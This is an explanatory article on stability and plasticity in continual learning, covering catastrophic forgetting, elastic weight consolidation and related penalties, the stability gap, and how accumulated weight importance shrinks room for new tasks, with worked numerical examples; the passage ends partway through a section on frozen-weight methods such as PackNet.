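# Stability and plasticity in continual learning: how protecting old tasks can block new ones, and what re-initialising weights does about it

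## What stability and plasticity mean when a network learns tasks in sequence

Continual learning means training a model on tasks one after another rather than all at once. The model should have both stability, meaning it keeps its performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity, meaning it can still learn the next task well within a fixed amount of training. People mostly manage both. Zenke and Laborieux point out in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) that learning to play volleyball does not impair anyone's ability to ride a bicycle, although the two skills use overlapping muscles and so, very likely, some of the same brain circuits. Artificial neural networks often lose their performance on an old task when trained on a new one, and protecting the old task can leave them unable to learn the new one.

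### How a network learns, and why it forgets

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights. A task is a set of inputs together with the outputs they should produce, and the loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The computer calculates the gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

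A model with only two weights can lose an old task while learning a new one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target output 2. The model initially outputs 0, so the gradient is −2 for each weight, and both weights rise together until they reach 1, where the loss is zero. Training then continues only on task B, whose one example has input (1, 0) and target output 3. Since x₂ is 0, the gradient for w₂ is 0 and w₂ stays at 1, while w₁ rises from 1 to 3. This solves task B, but the model now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 on task A instead of 2. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but gradient descent on B alone never reaches them because B's loss doesn't depend on w₂.

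A sharp fall of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported it in 1989, in an experiment that French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it got all of them right, then switched to the 17 that include a two. Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. In comparable experiments with word lists, though, people's old associations fade gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in a family of memory models. Further learning also did not reliably improve the models' ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse.

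A network that scores zero on an old task can still retain some of what it learned. French describes later work in which some networks that had apparently forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, though others showed no such advantage. French attributes forgetting mainly to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. Early remedies reduced forgetting by making the internal codes for different inputs overlap less, but in some domains these sparser codes generalised worse to new examples.

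### The dilemma and its history

The term "stability-plasticity dilemma" is older than these experiments. Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical models of the brain, had been writing about the dilemma since 1980, according to Grossberg (2013), *Adaptive resonance theory*. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (1984), Grossberg asked how a system achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". One of Grossberg's examples was the mapping from eye to hand that adults use to reach for things. It seems fixed, yet it adapts rapidly when a person puts on prisms that invert the view. If the mapping can change that fast, something must normally stop it from changing with every brief fluctuation.

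Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, argued that a recognition system on its own is either too rigid to form new categories for unfamiliar patterns or so unstable that it keeps recoding familiar ones. Their design adds an orienting subsystem, which detects when an input matches no stored category and starts a search for a new one. Grossberg also observes that catastrophic forgetting is a good property for motor learning, because the settings that suited an infant's arm would get in the way of controlling an adult's.

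Even a well-designed learner would face the dilemma, because its memory is finite. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory in which every unit connects to every other, can store about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or about 138 patterns in 1,000 units. Beyond that limit, it can no longer recall any of them. The remedy is to let old memories fade. Zenke and Laborieux warn that some authors also call this collapse catastrophic forgetting, though in work on deep networks the term means that new tasks overwrite old ones.

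Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place two problems at opposite ends of one continuum. A system with too much plasticity constantly forgets, and one with too much stability cannot learn new material efficiently. The continuum is helpful, but a network can be bad at both learning and remembering, which the continuum suggests is impossible. It also groups several failures that have little in common under "too much stability".

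### Three reasons for learning a new task badly

A constraint may be keeping the weights from moving to fit the new task. Suppose a spring in the two-weight model ties w₁ to its task-A value of 1 and is nine times as stiff as the pull of task B's loss. The weight then settles at 1.2 instead of 3, and the model outputs 1.2 where task B requires 3. Task B's gradient is still large there (−1.8), but the spring cancels it exactly. Learning resumes as soon as the spring is removed. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which works this way, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to the old task.

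A network may also have become hard to train even when no penalty holds its weights near their old values. Many older networks used sigmoid units, which turn any input into an output between 0 and 1. With a squared-error loss, the gradient that passes back through such a unit is proportional to output × (1 − output). This factor is 0.25 at an output of 0.5, but only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, at an output of 0.99. So if task A has driven a unit to 0.99 and task B needs it near 0, the error is close to its maximum but hardly any of it reaches the weights. Mermillod and colleagues call this state entrenchment. A known fix adds a constant of 0.1 to the factor. In their simulations of word learning, late-learned words were at a disadvantage only when the constant was left out. An earlier study had found the disadvantage even with the constant, so entrenchment is probably not its only cause.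 Modern networks use other kinds of unit, but they too can lose plasticity without any penalty.

In the remaining case, the weights are free to change and the gradients are healthy, but the old features are misleading for the new task. For example, a network may have learned to pick out ripe tomatoes by their redness and must now judge a variety that stays green when ripe. It starts from a feature that gives wrong answers, and by the end of its training budget it may perform worse than a network that started from random weights. This is called negative transfer. Conditioning experiments summarised by Grossberg show a related effect in animals. An animal first learns that a light precedes a shock, and then meets the light and a tone together before the same shock. Afterwards it shows little fear of the tone alone, because the light already predicted the shock. Animals that meet both cues from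 the start come to fear each of them. Earlier learning can also help with new tasks. Davidson (2020), in *Sequential Mastery of Multiple Visual Tasks*, found that a standard network learned new visual tasks faster as the number it had mastered grew.

All three can occur together, and a poor score on task B isn't enough to tell which is responsible, but they need different repairs. Fresh random weights can bring a stuck unit back into the range where gradients flow, and they can clear away a misleading feature. They don't remove a spring, which will pull the fresh weight back towards the old value.

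### Measuring each side

A network fits its training data when its loss on those examples is low, and it generalises when it also does well on examples it was not trained on. Plasticity can fail in either respect. The network may be unable to lower the training loss on a new task, or it may lower that loss but still do worse on unseen data than a fresh network would. The blocked animal fails in the second way, since its predictions are right throughout training and wrong only when the tone comes alone.

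The most common measures use unseen test data. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, write aₖⱼ for the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to k. Average accuracy is the mean over all the tasks so far:

Aₖ = (aₖ₁ + aₖ₂ + … + aₖₖ) / k

It hides which side has failed. A network with 90% on the old task and 50% on the new one gets the same average as a network with the figures reversed. Forgetting on task j is therefore the best accuracy the network ever had on it, minus the accuracy now. If accuracy on task 1 runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four tasks, forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure starts from the accuracy just after task 1 and gives 0.2, which misses the improvement in between. Intransigence is the corresponding measure for the new task:

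Iₖ = rₖ − aₖₖ

Here rₖ is a reference model's accuracy on task k after training on the data of all k tasks together. If the reference model reaches 0.95 and the continual learner reaches 0.80, intransigence is 0.15.

Chaudhry and colleagues applied these measures to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they split into five tasks of two digits each. In the harder version of the test the network must choose among all the digits so far, with no hint about which task an image belongs to. After the fifth task they found:

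| Training method | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no old images | 38.0% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, no old images | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| No penalty, 10 old images per digit | 73.7% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, 10 old images per digit | 79.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Without old images, the penalty cuts forgetting from 0.62 to 0.08 but raises intransigence from 0.29 to 0.77. Yet the two don't simply trade off against each other, since the network without a penalty does badly on both. Much of the 0.77 also cannot be due to the penalty alone, because storing ten images per digit lowers intransigence to 0.22 with the penalty still in place. Chaudhry and colleagues explain that a network training only on eights and nines gets no practice at telling them from the earlier digits. The gap between 0.22 and 0.03 in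 the lower half of the table is probably a fairer estimate of how much the penalty itself raises intransigence.

Intransigence also depends on the choice of reference. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network with a few stored images and no penalty had an intransigence of −0.3, which means it beat the reference on the newest task. It had also forgotten most of the earlier tasks, with a forgetting score of 0.64. Presumably it favoured the newest classes, while the reference had to perform well on all 100.

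Measuring intransigence requires training a new reference model for every task, which takes a lot of compute over hundreds of tasks. Online accuracy takes less compute to measure. The experimenter tests the network on each new batch of examples just before training on it, and averages the results over the task. If the tasks are equally hard and the average falls from the first task to the hundredth, the network is losing plasticity. Online accuracy reflects how quickly the network learns as well as how well it performs in the end. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* also accounts for speed, using a plasticity score that divides final performance by the number of passes through the data needed to reach it. A network that reaches 0.9 in 10 passes scores 0.09, and one that takes 30 passes scores 0.03.

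A probe task measures plasticity more cleanly. The experimenter trains a copy of the network on a held-out task, records how well it learns, and discards the copy. Because the probe is the same every time, changes in the score cannot come from changes in task difficulty. The copy can also train without the penalty that protects old tasks, so a poor result points to the state of the weights rather than the penalty's restriction on them, though it may still reflect features that are misleading for the probe task.

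### Permuted MNIST

Many experiments in this field use a sequence of tasks called permuted MNIST. For each task, the experimenter picks a random reordering of the pixels and applies it to every digit image, leaving the labels unchanged. A fully connected network's structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so every reordered version is exactly as hard for it as the original, though each needs a different solution. Experimenters can generate a practically endless supply of tasks this way, and if a network does worse on the fiftieth than on the first, the cause is a change in the network rather than a harder task.

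Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on three such tasks in a row. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell steeply. With equally stiff springs on all the weights, task A suffered much less, but the network could not learn task B properly, as in the two-weight example but in a network of realistic size. Elastic weight consolidation let it learn B without losing A. The benchmark is artificial, and it is easier than it looks because the labels never change, so the layers near the output can serve every task. Measurements of which weights each task relied on showed that the tasks did share these layers.

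### Whether the old data remain available

So far, task A's data have been unavailable once training on B began. If they are still available, the simplest way to prevent forgetting is to mix them with B's data, because gradient descent then lowers the loss on both tasks together. In the two-weight model, it would find (3, −1). Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the number of stored examples has to grow with the number of tasks. Replay, which trains on stored old examples alongside the new data, often needs only a small sample, but how small depends on the problem. Chaudhry and colleagues found that a network without any penalty matched the penalised ones on MNIST once it had 20 old images per class, or 0.4% of the data. On CIFAR-100, it needed 200 per class, or 40% of the data.

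Re-initialising weights also does more harm when the old data is gone. Someone who still has every old example can replace all the weights with random ones and train again on everything, which only takes more computing time. If no old examples remain, the weights are the only record of the old tasks, and whatever the replaced ones stored is lost.

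## How a consolidation penalty stops weights from moving

A consolidation penalty protects what a network learned on task A without reusing task A's examples. For each weight, it uses the value at the end of task A, called the anchor, and a measure of the weight's importance to task A. During training on task B, the penalty increases the loss as weights move away from their anchors, and the increase is steeper for more important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known consolidation penalty.

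### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Write θ for all the network's weights together and θᵢ for one of them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues begin by asking which weights are most probable given the data from both tasks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given some data is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability that those weights assign to the data. The data can arrive in instalments, so the result after task A becomes the starting point for task B:

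log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The term log p(B | θ) is task B's ordinary loss with the sign reversed, and computing it requires only task B's data. Everything task A contributes is in log p(θ | A). Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, because doing so would require scoring every possible combination of weights, so EWC approximates it.

Training on task A should end near a peak of log p(θ | A), at the anchor θ*. The slope is zero at a peak, so for small movements the fall in log probability depends only on the curvature. EWC keeps only the curvature, which amounts to treating p(θ | A) as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on θ* (a Laplace approximation). If the curve is narrow along some weight, even a small change to that weight makes task A's data much less probable.

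A complete account of the curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, or about a million million numbers for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only one number per weight, from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢ = average of [∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ]², at θ = θ*

x is an input from task A, and y is an output drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. The derivative measures how sensitive the network's prediction for one example is to the weight. These derivatives average to zero, but their squares do not, so a weight that strongly affects the predictions for many examples gets a high F. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this quantity partly because, near a minimum, it equals the second derivative of the loss, which is the curvature required for the Gaussian. It can also be computed from first derivatives alone, and it is never negative, so the penalty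 never decreases as a weight moves away from its old value.

Taking the logarithm of the Gaussian and reversing the sign gives the loss that EWC minimises during task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

If the two tasks have the same number of examples, and L_B and F are both averages over examples, the derivation gives a penalty strength λ of 1. In practice, experimenters tune λ. For a network that played Atari games, Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched over values and chose 400.

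The diagonal penalty ignores that a change in one weight can offset a change in another, as the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows. With half the squared error as the loss, Fᵢ is the average of xᵢ², so task A's single input (1, 1) gives both weights an importance of 1. But task A only requires the weights to sum to 2, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change its loss. A penalty built from the full matrix would be (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero at (3, −1), the solution to both tasks. The diagonal penalty penalises each weight's movement separately. Under it, w₂ stays at 1 because task B's gradient with respect to w₂ is zero, and w₁ stops somewhere between 1 and 3.

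Other penalties have the same quadratic form but measure importance differently. During training on task A, Synaptic Intelligence keeps a running total of how much each weight's movements have lowered the loss, then divides the total by the square of the distance the weight moved. Zenke and Laborieux point out that this total can be computed locally at each weight during learning, whereas EWC needs a separate phase after task A to compute F. In a simple case the two measures differ only by a factor of two. A weight that moves a distance d to the bottom of a parabola with curvature h lowers the loss by hd²/2, and dividing by d² gives h/2. This is half of EWC's value, so doubling λ gives the same penalty. Memory Aware Synapses measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. It doesn't use the loss, so it needs no labels. *Neurodevelopment as blueprint* compares it with other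 methods on a simulated four-legged robot.

### Where a weight comes to rest

Under any of these penalties, the gradient for a single weight during task B has two parts:

g_new + λF(θ − θ*)

Here g_new is the gradient of task B's own loss, and the rest is the pull towards the anchor. At the first step the weight is still at its anchor, so the pull is zero however large λF is, and the weight moves as if there were no penalty. The pull then grows in proportion to the weight's distance from the anchor until it cancels g_new, and the weight stops there, as in the earlier spring example.

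The simplest example has one weight, with its old optimum at 0 and its new optimum at 1. Let task B's loss be (h/2)(θ − 1)² with curvature h = 1, so that g_new = θ − 1. The two parts cancel where h(θ − 1) + λFθ = 0, which gives

θ = h / (h + λF)

| λF | Resting point | Task B's gradient there | Task B's loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.405 |
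| 99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.490 |

Task B's loss was 0.5 before training began, so training with λF = 99 has barely reduced it. With λF = 9 and a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves from 0 to 0.05 in the first step. At the second step, task B's gradient is −0.95 and the penalty's pull is 0.45, so the weight moves only half as far, to 0.075. It reaches 0.0875 at the third step and continues to approach 0.1 without passing it.

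More training does not help, because the combined loss is lowest at 0.1. Resetting the weight to a random value does not help either. If the new value were 5, for example, the pull would be 45, and training would return the weight to 0.1.

The last two columns of the table also suggest a way to tell why a weight has stopped moving. Its total gradient is close to zero both when the penalty holds it in place and when its unit no longer passes any gradient back. Computing task B's gradient without the penalty distinguishes the two cases. At λF = 99 this gradient is −0.99, almost as large as the −1 at the start of training. It would be close to zero for a unit that passes no gradient back.

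### Held and free weights in the same network

Task B may not need the weights that task A relies on. Suppose the output is θ₁ + θ₂, both anchors are 0, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If θ₁ has λF = 99 and θ₂ has no penalty, training ends with θ₁ back at its anchor and θ₂ = 1, so the output reaches the target. If both weights have λF = 99, each stops at 1/101 and the output is only about 0.02.

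How far the output moves depends on the number of weights as well as their stiffness. If the output is the sum of n held weights, each with λF = 99, it settles at n/(n + 99). That is 0.5 for 99 weights and 0.99 for 9,900, although each of the 9,900 moves by only about 0.0001. This supports an argument Kirkpatrick and colleagues give for why EWC should work, that a network with far more weights than it needs has many solutions to task B, and one of them probably lies close to the solution for task A. A real task B constrains the same weights in many different ways, though, so they have less freedom to move than in this example.

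*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) studies the division between held and free weights in a small network that can also be analysed mathematically. A "student" network with two hidden units learned to copy one "teacher" network and then another, each with a single hidden unit. By the end of the first task, one of the student's units had specialised and the other was almost inactive. Without a penalty, the student tended to re-use the specialised unit for a similar second task and to use the spare unit for a very different one. Forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar and training changed both units.

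A strong EWC penalty made the network learn the second task with its spare unit. At λ = 10,000 the learning curves were nearly identical for almost every degree of similarity between the tasks, because learning the second task had become much like learning from scratch with a blank unit. Lee and colleagues compare this to freezing the specialised unit. The penalty protected the first task well enough to beat replay when the tasks were moderately similar, but replay did far better when they were nearly identical or unrelated. If a network's free units have lost their plasticity, protecting the others leaves no units that can learn the second task.

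### The comparison on permuted MNIST

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on permuted MNIST, making 20 passes through the data for each task. The network could not learn task B properly under a uniform penalty, which gives every weight the same importance, but it could with EWC. The two-weight example helps to explain this difference.

Suppose task A depends on θ₁ but not on θ₂. A uniform penalty strong enough to hold θ₁ in place holds θ₂ just as firmly, so the output for task B stays near 0.02. Weakening the penalty until the network can learn task B also lets θ₁ move. EWC gives θ₂ an importance of zero, so θ₂ can move freely. The weights in the real network divide much less cleanly between the tasks, but a penalty that varies from weight to weight can still protect task A while leaving some weights free to learn task B.

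Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared EWC with plain training with dropout, which switches off random units during training, on a longer sequence of permutations. Earlier work had achieved reasonable results on at most two permutations. For the dropout network, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and stopped training early when the error on the tasks so far began to rise. Its performance still got worse as tasks accumulated, whereas the error with EWC grew only modestly.

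They then tested EWC on ten Atari games in a changing order, with a score of 1 for reaching human level on a game. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it fell short of ten separate networks trained on one game each. The network was also protected by weights reserved for each game and a short-term store of recent play, so the permuted MNIST comparison is cleaner evidence for what the penalty itself does.

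### How stiff weights limit the learning rate

A penalty can also slow down weights that it does not hold. In the one-weight example, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the resting point by

1 − η(h + λF)

The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/(h + λF). With h = 1 and λF = 99, the limit is 0.02. At η = 0.01 the factor is 0, and the weight reaches its resting point of 0.01 in a single step. At η = 0.03 the factor is −2, so with each step the weight jumps to the other side of the resting point and lands twice as far away. After ten steps it is more than 10 units away.

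All the weights usually share one learning rate, so the stiffest weight limits how fast the rest can learn. At η = 0.01, each step multiplies the error of a free weight with h = 1 by 0.99, so cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 460 steps. At η = 0.5, which would be safe without the stiff weight, it takes seven. After 100 steps at η = 0.01, the free weight has covered only 63% of the distance to its optimum. An experimenter measuring plasticity at that point would record a failure to learn, although nothing is holding this weight in place and more training would fix it.

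The limit is looser at smaller learning rates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 in their three-task comparison, which keeps plain gradient descent stable until h + λF reaches 2,000. In a real network the weights interact, so the limit depends on the direction in which the combined loss curves most sharply, and that direction may involve many weights. The formula does not hold exactly for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients.

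One remedy is to take the two parts of the gradient separately. First take an ordinary step on task B's loss alone, arriving at a value θ′. Then apply the penalty by moving to a weighted average of θ′ and the anchor:

θ ← (θ′ + ηλFθ*) / (1 + ηλF)

An average of two points lies between them, so the pull can never move the weight past its anchor. In the example, this update is stable at η = 0.5 even with λF = 99, and the free weight again converges in seven steps. The held weight still settles at 0.01 because the method doesn't change where the forces balance.

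### The early dip in old-task performance

The pull is weakest when training on task B begins, and this visibly affects task A. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. They found that old-task accuracy often dropped sharply just after the switch to a new task and then partly or fully recovered, which they called the stability gap. It appeared with replay, methods that keep the network's outputs close to their old values, EWC and Synaptic Intelligence.

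The usual way of testing hides the gap. On a sequence of 20 tasks made from small photographs, a network with replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%. De Lange and colleagues also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any point after the network learned it, and these lows averaged 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 steps would have given an average of 3.6%. The gap also widened as tasks became less alike. When the researchers rotated MNIST digits by 80 degrees per task instead of 10, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, but the average low fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

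They explain this by splitting the gradient into a part that improves performance on the new task and a part that protects the old ones. For EWC, the protecting part is the penalty's pull toward the old weights, which is exactly zero at the first step. For replay, it is the gradient on the stored examples, which is close to zero because the network has just finished learning them. In both cases, the new task almost entirely determines the first few updates. Protection builds up only after those updates have done some damage to the old tasks, and much of the apparent retention comes from the network relearning what it lost.

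With a single weight and a small learning rate, there is movement away from the anchor but no recovery, because the weight approaches its resting point and stays there. Adding a free weight produces both. Take the output θ₁ + θ₂ with target 1 again, with λF = 9 for θ₁, no penalty on θ₂, and a learning rate of 0.05:

| Steps taken | Held weight θ₁ | Free weight θ₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
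| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.084 | 0.176 | 0.260 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

In the first step the two weights move equally far, as if neither had a penalty. The held weight, θ₁, keeps moving away from its anchor until the fourth step. By then the free weight has reduced the new task's error enough that the penalty on θ₁ outweighs the new task's push, and θ₁ returns to its anchor. Task A depends on θ₁, so its performance gets worse and then recovers. Testing task A only at the start and after step 100 would show almost no forgetting.

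The excursion was avoidable, since moving θ₂ from 0 to 1 would have solved task B without changing θ₁. Large networks can have such paths too. In the public lecture *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, van de Ven (2026) described a straight line from the weights after task 1 to weights that solve both tasks. Performance on task 1 stays high along this line, but gradient descent takes a different path.

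A more accurate penalty would not be enough to close the gap. The penalty stands in for task A's loss, so at best it would match that loss exactly, as training on all the old data does. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, still found the gap when training on all the old data. *Chunking* (2023) reports similar drops without a change of task, when a network moves to a new batch of data of the same kind. The suggested cause is that the network does poorly on the unfamiliar examples at first, so they produce large gradients.

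*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, November 2026) extended the finding to networks that learn by trial and error. Each task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with the sensor readings rotated differently each time. After each switch, the network trained on equal shares of experience from every task so far. With all four learning algorithms tested, performance on earlier tasks, averaged over 50 runs, still dropped sharply after at least one switch. The pattern was the same whether the optimiser was reset at the switch or kept its state. For two of the algorithms, performance on task 1 dipped during training but stayed high along straight lines between the weights at the end of successive tasks. This supports van de Ven's point about the path, although for the other two algorithms performance also dropped markedly along the straight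 lines.

These networks had no penalty, so the gap also occurs without EWC, but the 2022 work remains the direct evidence for penalties. Researchers at Groningen and Leuven have also asked whether people briefly forget an old skill when they start learning a new one. An article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* discusses the question, according to *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), a Dutch-language news item from Rijksuniversiteit Groningen.

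### Varying the strength of the penalty

If the risk of forgetting is greatest just after a task switch, one option is to make the penalty stronger then and weaker later. Changing λ can't affect the first step, because λ multiplies a distance of zero. But a larger λ over the next few steps can stop the weights from drifting as far from their old values, and lowering it afterwards gives them more room to learn.

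In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser that adjusts λ automatically. It sets a budget for how far the weights as a whole may drift from the anchor. It raises λ when the drift is more than 5% over the budget and lowers λ when the drift is more than 5% under. The budget is based on a bound on how much drift can shrink the correct class's lead. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance d changes the network's score for any class by at most Cd. The correct class's score can then fall by at most Cd while its nearest rival's rises by at most Cd, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Cd. If C is 0.5 and the correct class leads by 0.3, the prediction stays correct for any drift below 0.3.

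The test of STABLE used 100 tasks of two image classes each and trained small matrices added to a large pre-trained network whose own weights stayed fixed. With the ordinary Adam optimiser, final average accuracy was 0.66%, and resetting Adam's internal state at each task switch did not prevent this collapse. With STABLE it was 73.12%, against 79.85% for training on all the classes together. A fixed pull did worse than STABLE even after tuning. After each switch, the weights still drifted quickly past the budget before the rising penalty drew them back, so STABLE shortens the early drift but does not prevent it.

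STABLE uses the same λ for every weight, regardless of importance, yet Li and colleagues report that it beat EWC on the same model. This seems to conflict with the permuted MNIST result, where a uniform penalty blocked task B. The results probably differ partly because the strength of STABLE's penalty changes and partly because its weights had little to learn. The pre-trained network already produced useful features for most images. The classifier compared an image's features with the average for each class, and it could compute averages for new classes without changing any weights. In the permuted MNIST experiment, the network started from scratch, and a new arrangement of pixels required substantial changes to the weights near the input.

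## Why the room for new tasks shrinks as tasks accumulate

A penalty that protects one old task can leave many weights free to change. By the third task, it has to protect two old tasks, and EWC adds together each weight's importance to both. Importance is never negative, so the total never falls as tasks accumulate, and a weight never becomes easier to move.

### How importance adds up

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, worked out what EWC's Bayesian derivation implies for more than two tasks. Before task C, the penalty should be

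(λ/2) Σ (F_Aᵢ + F_Bᵢ)(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where θ* holds the weights at the end of task B. There is only one anchor, the latest, and one running total of importance per weight, so the storage does not grow with the number of tasks.

In an example with a single weight, the losses of tasks A, B and C are lowest at 0, 1 and 2, each task has curvature and importance 1, and λ = 1. After task A the weight is at 0. Task B moves it halfway to 1, to 0.5. The total importance is then 2, so task C moves the weight only a third of the way from 0.5 to 2, and it stops at 1. Each stopping point is the average of the optima so far, which is where training on those tasks together would have ended. Some of the shrinkage is therefore correct. If every task constrains a weight, each new one should affect its value less.

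The original description of EWC suggests a separate penalty for each old task, each with its own anchor. Huszár argues that this counts the early tasks twice. In the example, the anchors would be 0 and 0.5, and task C would leave the weight at 0.83 instead of 1. The anchor at 0.5 is already a compromise between tasks A and B, so A counts one and a half times and B only half. The springs' total stiffness is unchanged, but they pull the weight too far towards the oldest solution. A larger λ for later tasks partly offsets this, so experimenters who tune λ for each task may never notice the bias.

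### One pattern after another

Kirkpatrick and colleagues analysed a linear model that learns to associate random patterns with random binary outputs. Each pattern is a new task, and all the tasks share all the weights. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues extended the analysis to a network with a hidden layer in *NORACL* (2026). One term of their printed update contains a stray factor of the target output, but the result is easy to derive from the loss.

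Let the model have M weights, and let each entry of a pattern x be +1/√M or −1/√M, so that the squares of the entries sum to 1. The output is w·x and the loss is half the squared error. Importance is then the average of xᵢ², so each pattern adds 1/M to the importance of every weight, and after t patterns the total is t/M. With λ = 1, the loss for the next pattern, whose target is y, is

½(w·x − y)² + ½(t/M)|w − w*|²

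Write e for the error before training, y − w*·x. The gradient of the first term always points along x, so the weights move along x to some point w* + ax, which changes the output by a. The loss becomes ½(a − e)² + ½(t/M)a². It is lowest where (a − e) + (t/M)a = 0, which gives

a = e × M / (M + t)

Training therefore corrects a share M/(M + t) of the new pattern's error. For M = 100:

| Earlier patterns (t) | Share of the error corrected |
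|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 900 | 0.1 |
| 9,900 | 0.01 |

Raghunathan and colleagues describe this share as falling in proportion to 1/t, which is accurate only once t is well above M. Doubling t from 10 to 20 lowers the share from 0.91 to 0.83, whereas doubling t from 9,900 roughly halves the share.

Losing plasticity does protect the old patterns somewhat. Random patterns overlap slightly, so learning a new one erases a little of the old ones. Without a penalty, each new pattern erases on average 1/M of every earlier trace. With M = 100 weights, a pattern from 50 steps ago keeps about 61% of its strength, and one from 900 steps ago keeps almost nothing. With the penalty, the erasure shrinks along with the learning, and all the patterns, old and new, end up equally strong on average. After 1,001 patterns that strength is only 0.09, and the interference from all the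 other patterns is about three times as large. The model can no longer recall any of them reliably, while a model without a penalty can still recall the latest ones.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same crossover with 1,000 weights. They counted a pattern as retained if its signal was stronger than the noise. When the number of patterns was close to the number of weights, EWC retained a larger share of them than plain gradient descent, but when there were far more patterns than weights, it retained a smaller share. They compare this to the collapse of an overloaded Hopfield network, which cannot store new patterns either. They did not see this collapse on permuted MNIST or Atari games, probably because those networks were well below capacity.

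### What the diagonal approximation costs

Much of this shortage arises because the diagonal penalty pulls each weight back to its anchor separately. In the two-weight model, the anchor after task A is (1, 1). If the next task has input (1, −1) and target 2, the weights (2, 0) solve both tasks. But with the diagonal penalty and λ = 1, training stops at about (1.67, 0.33), where the output is 1.33. This corrects two-thirds of the error, matching M/(M + t) for M = 2 and t = 1.

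The full matrix would let the model completely learn any pattern at right angles to all the earlier ones without disturbing them. The model could also completely learn a partly new pattern by moving the weights only along the part that the earlier patterns don't cover. With 100 weights, this works for about 100 random patterns. After that, the earlier patterns cover every direction, so any movement disturbs at least one of them. Under the diagonal penalty, the model corrects only half the error by then. A better penalty would therefore postpone the shortage of room, but couldn't prevent it while the number of weights is fixed.

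### Frozen weights and protected directions

Some methods replace the spring with a hard constraint, the limiting case in which the stiffness is infinite for whatever the method protects and zero for everything else.

PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik introduced in 2018, protects individual weights. After each task, it prunes the less important weights, freeing them for the next task, and freezes the rest with a binary mask. If every task froze half of the remaining free weights, only about 3% would still be free after five tasks. Later tasks can reuse the frozen weights but cannot change them. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that such methods usually need to know which task an input belongs to in order to select the right mask.

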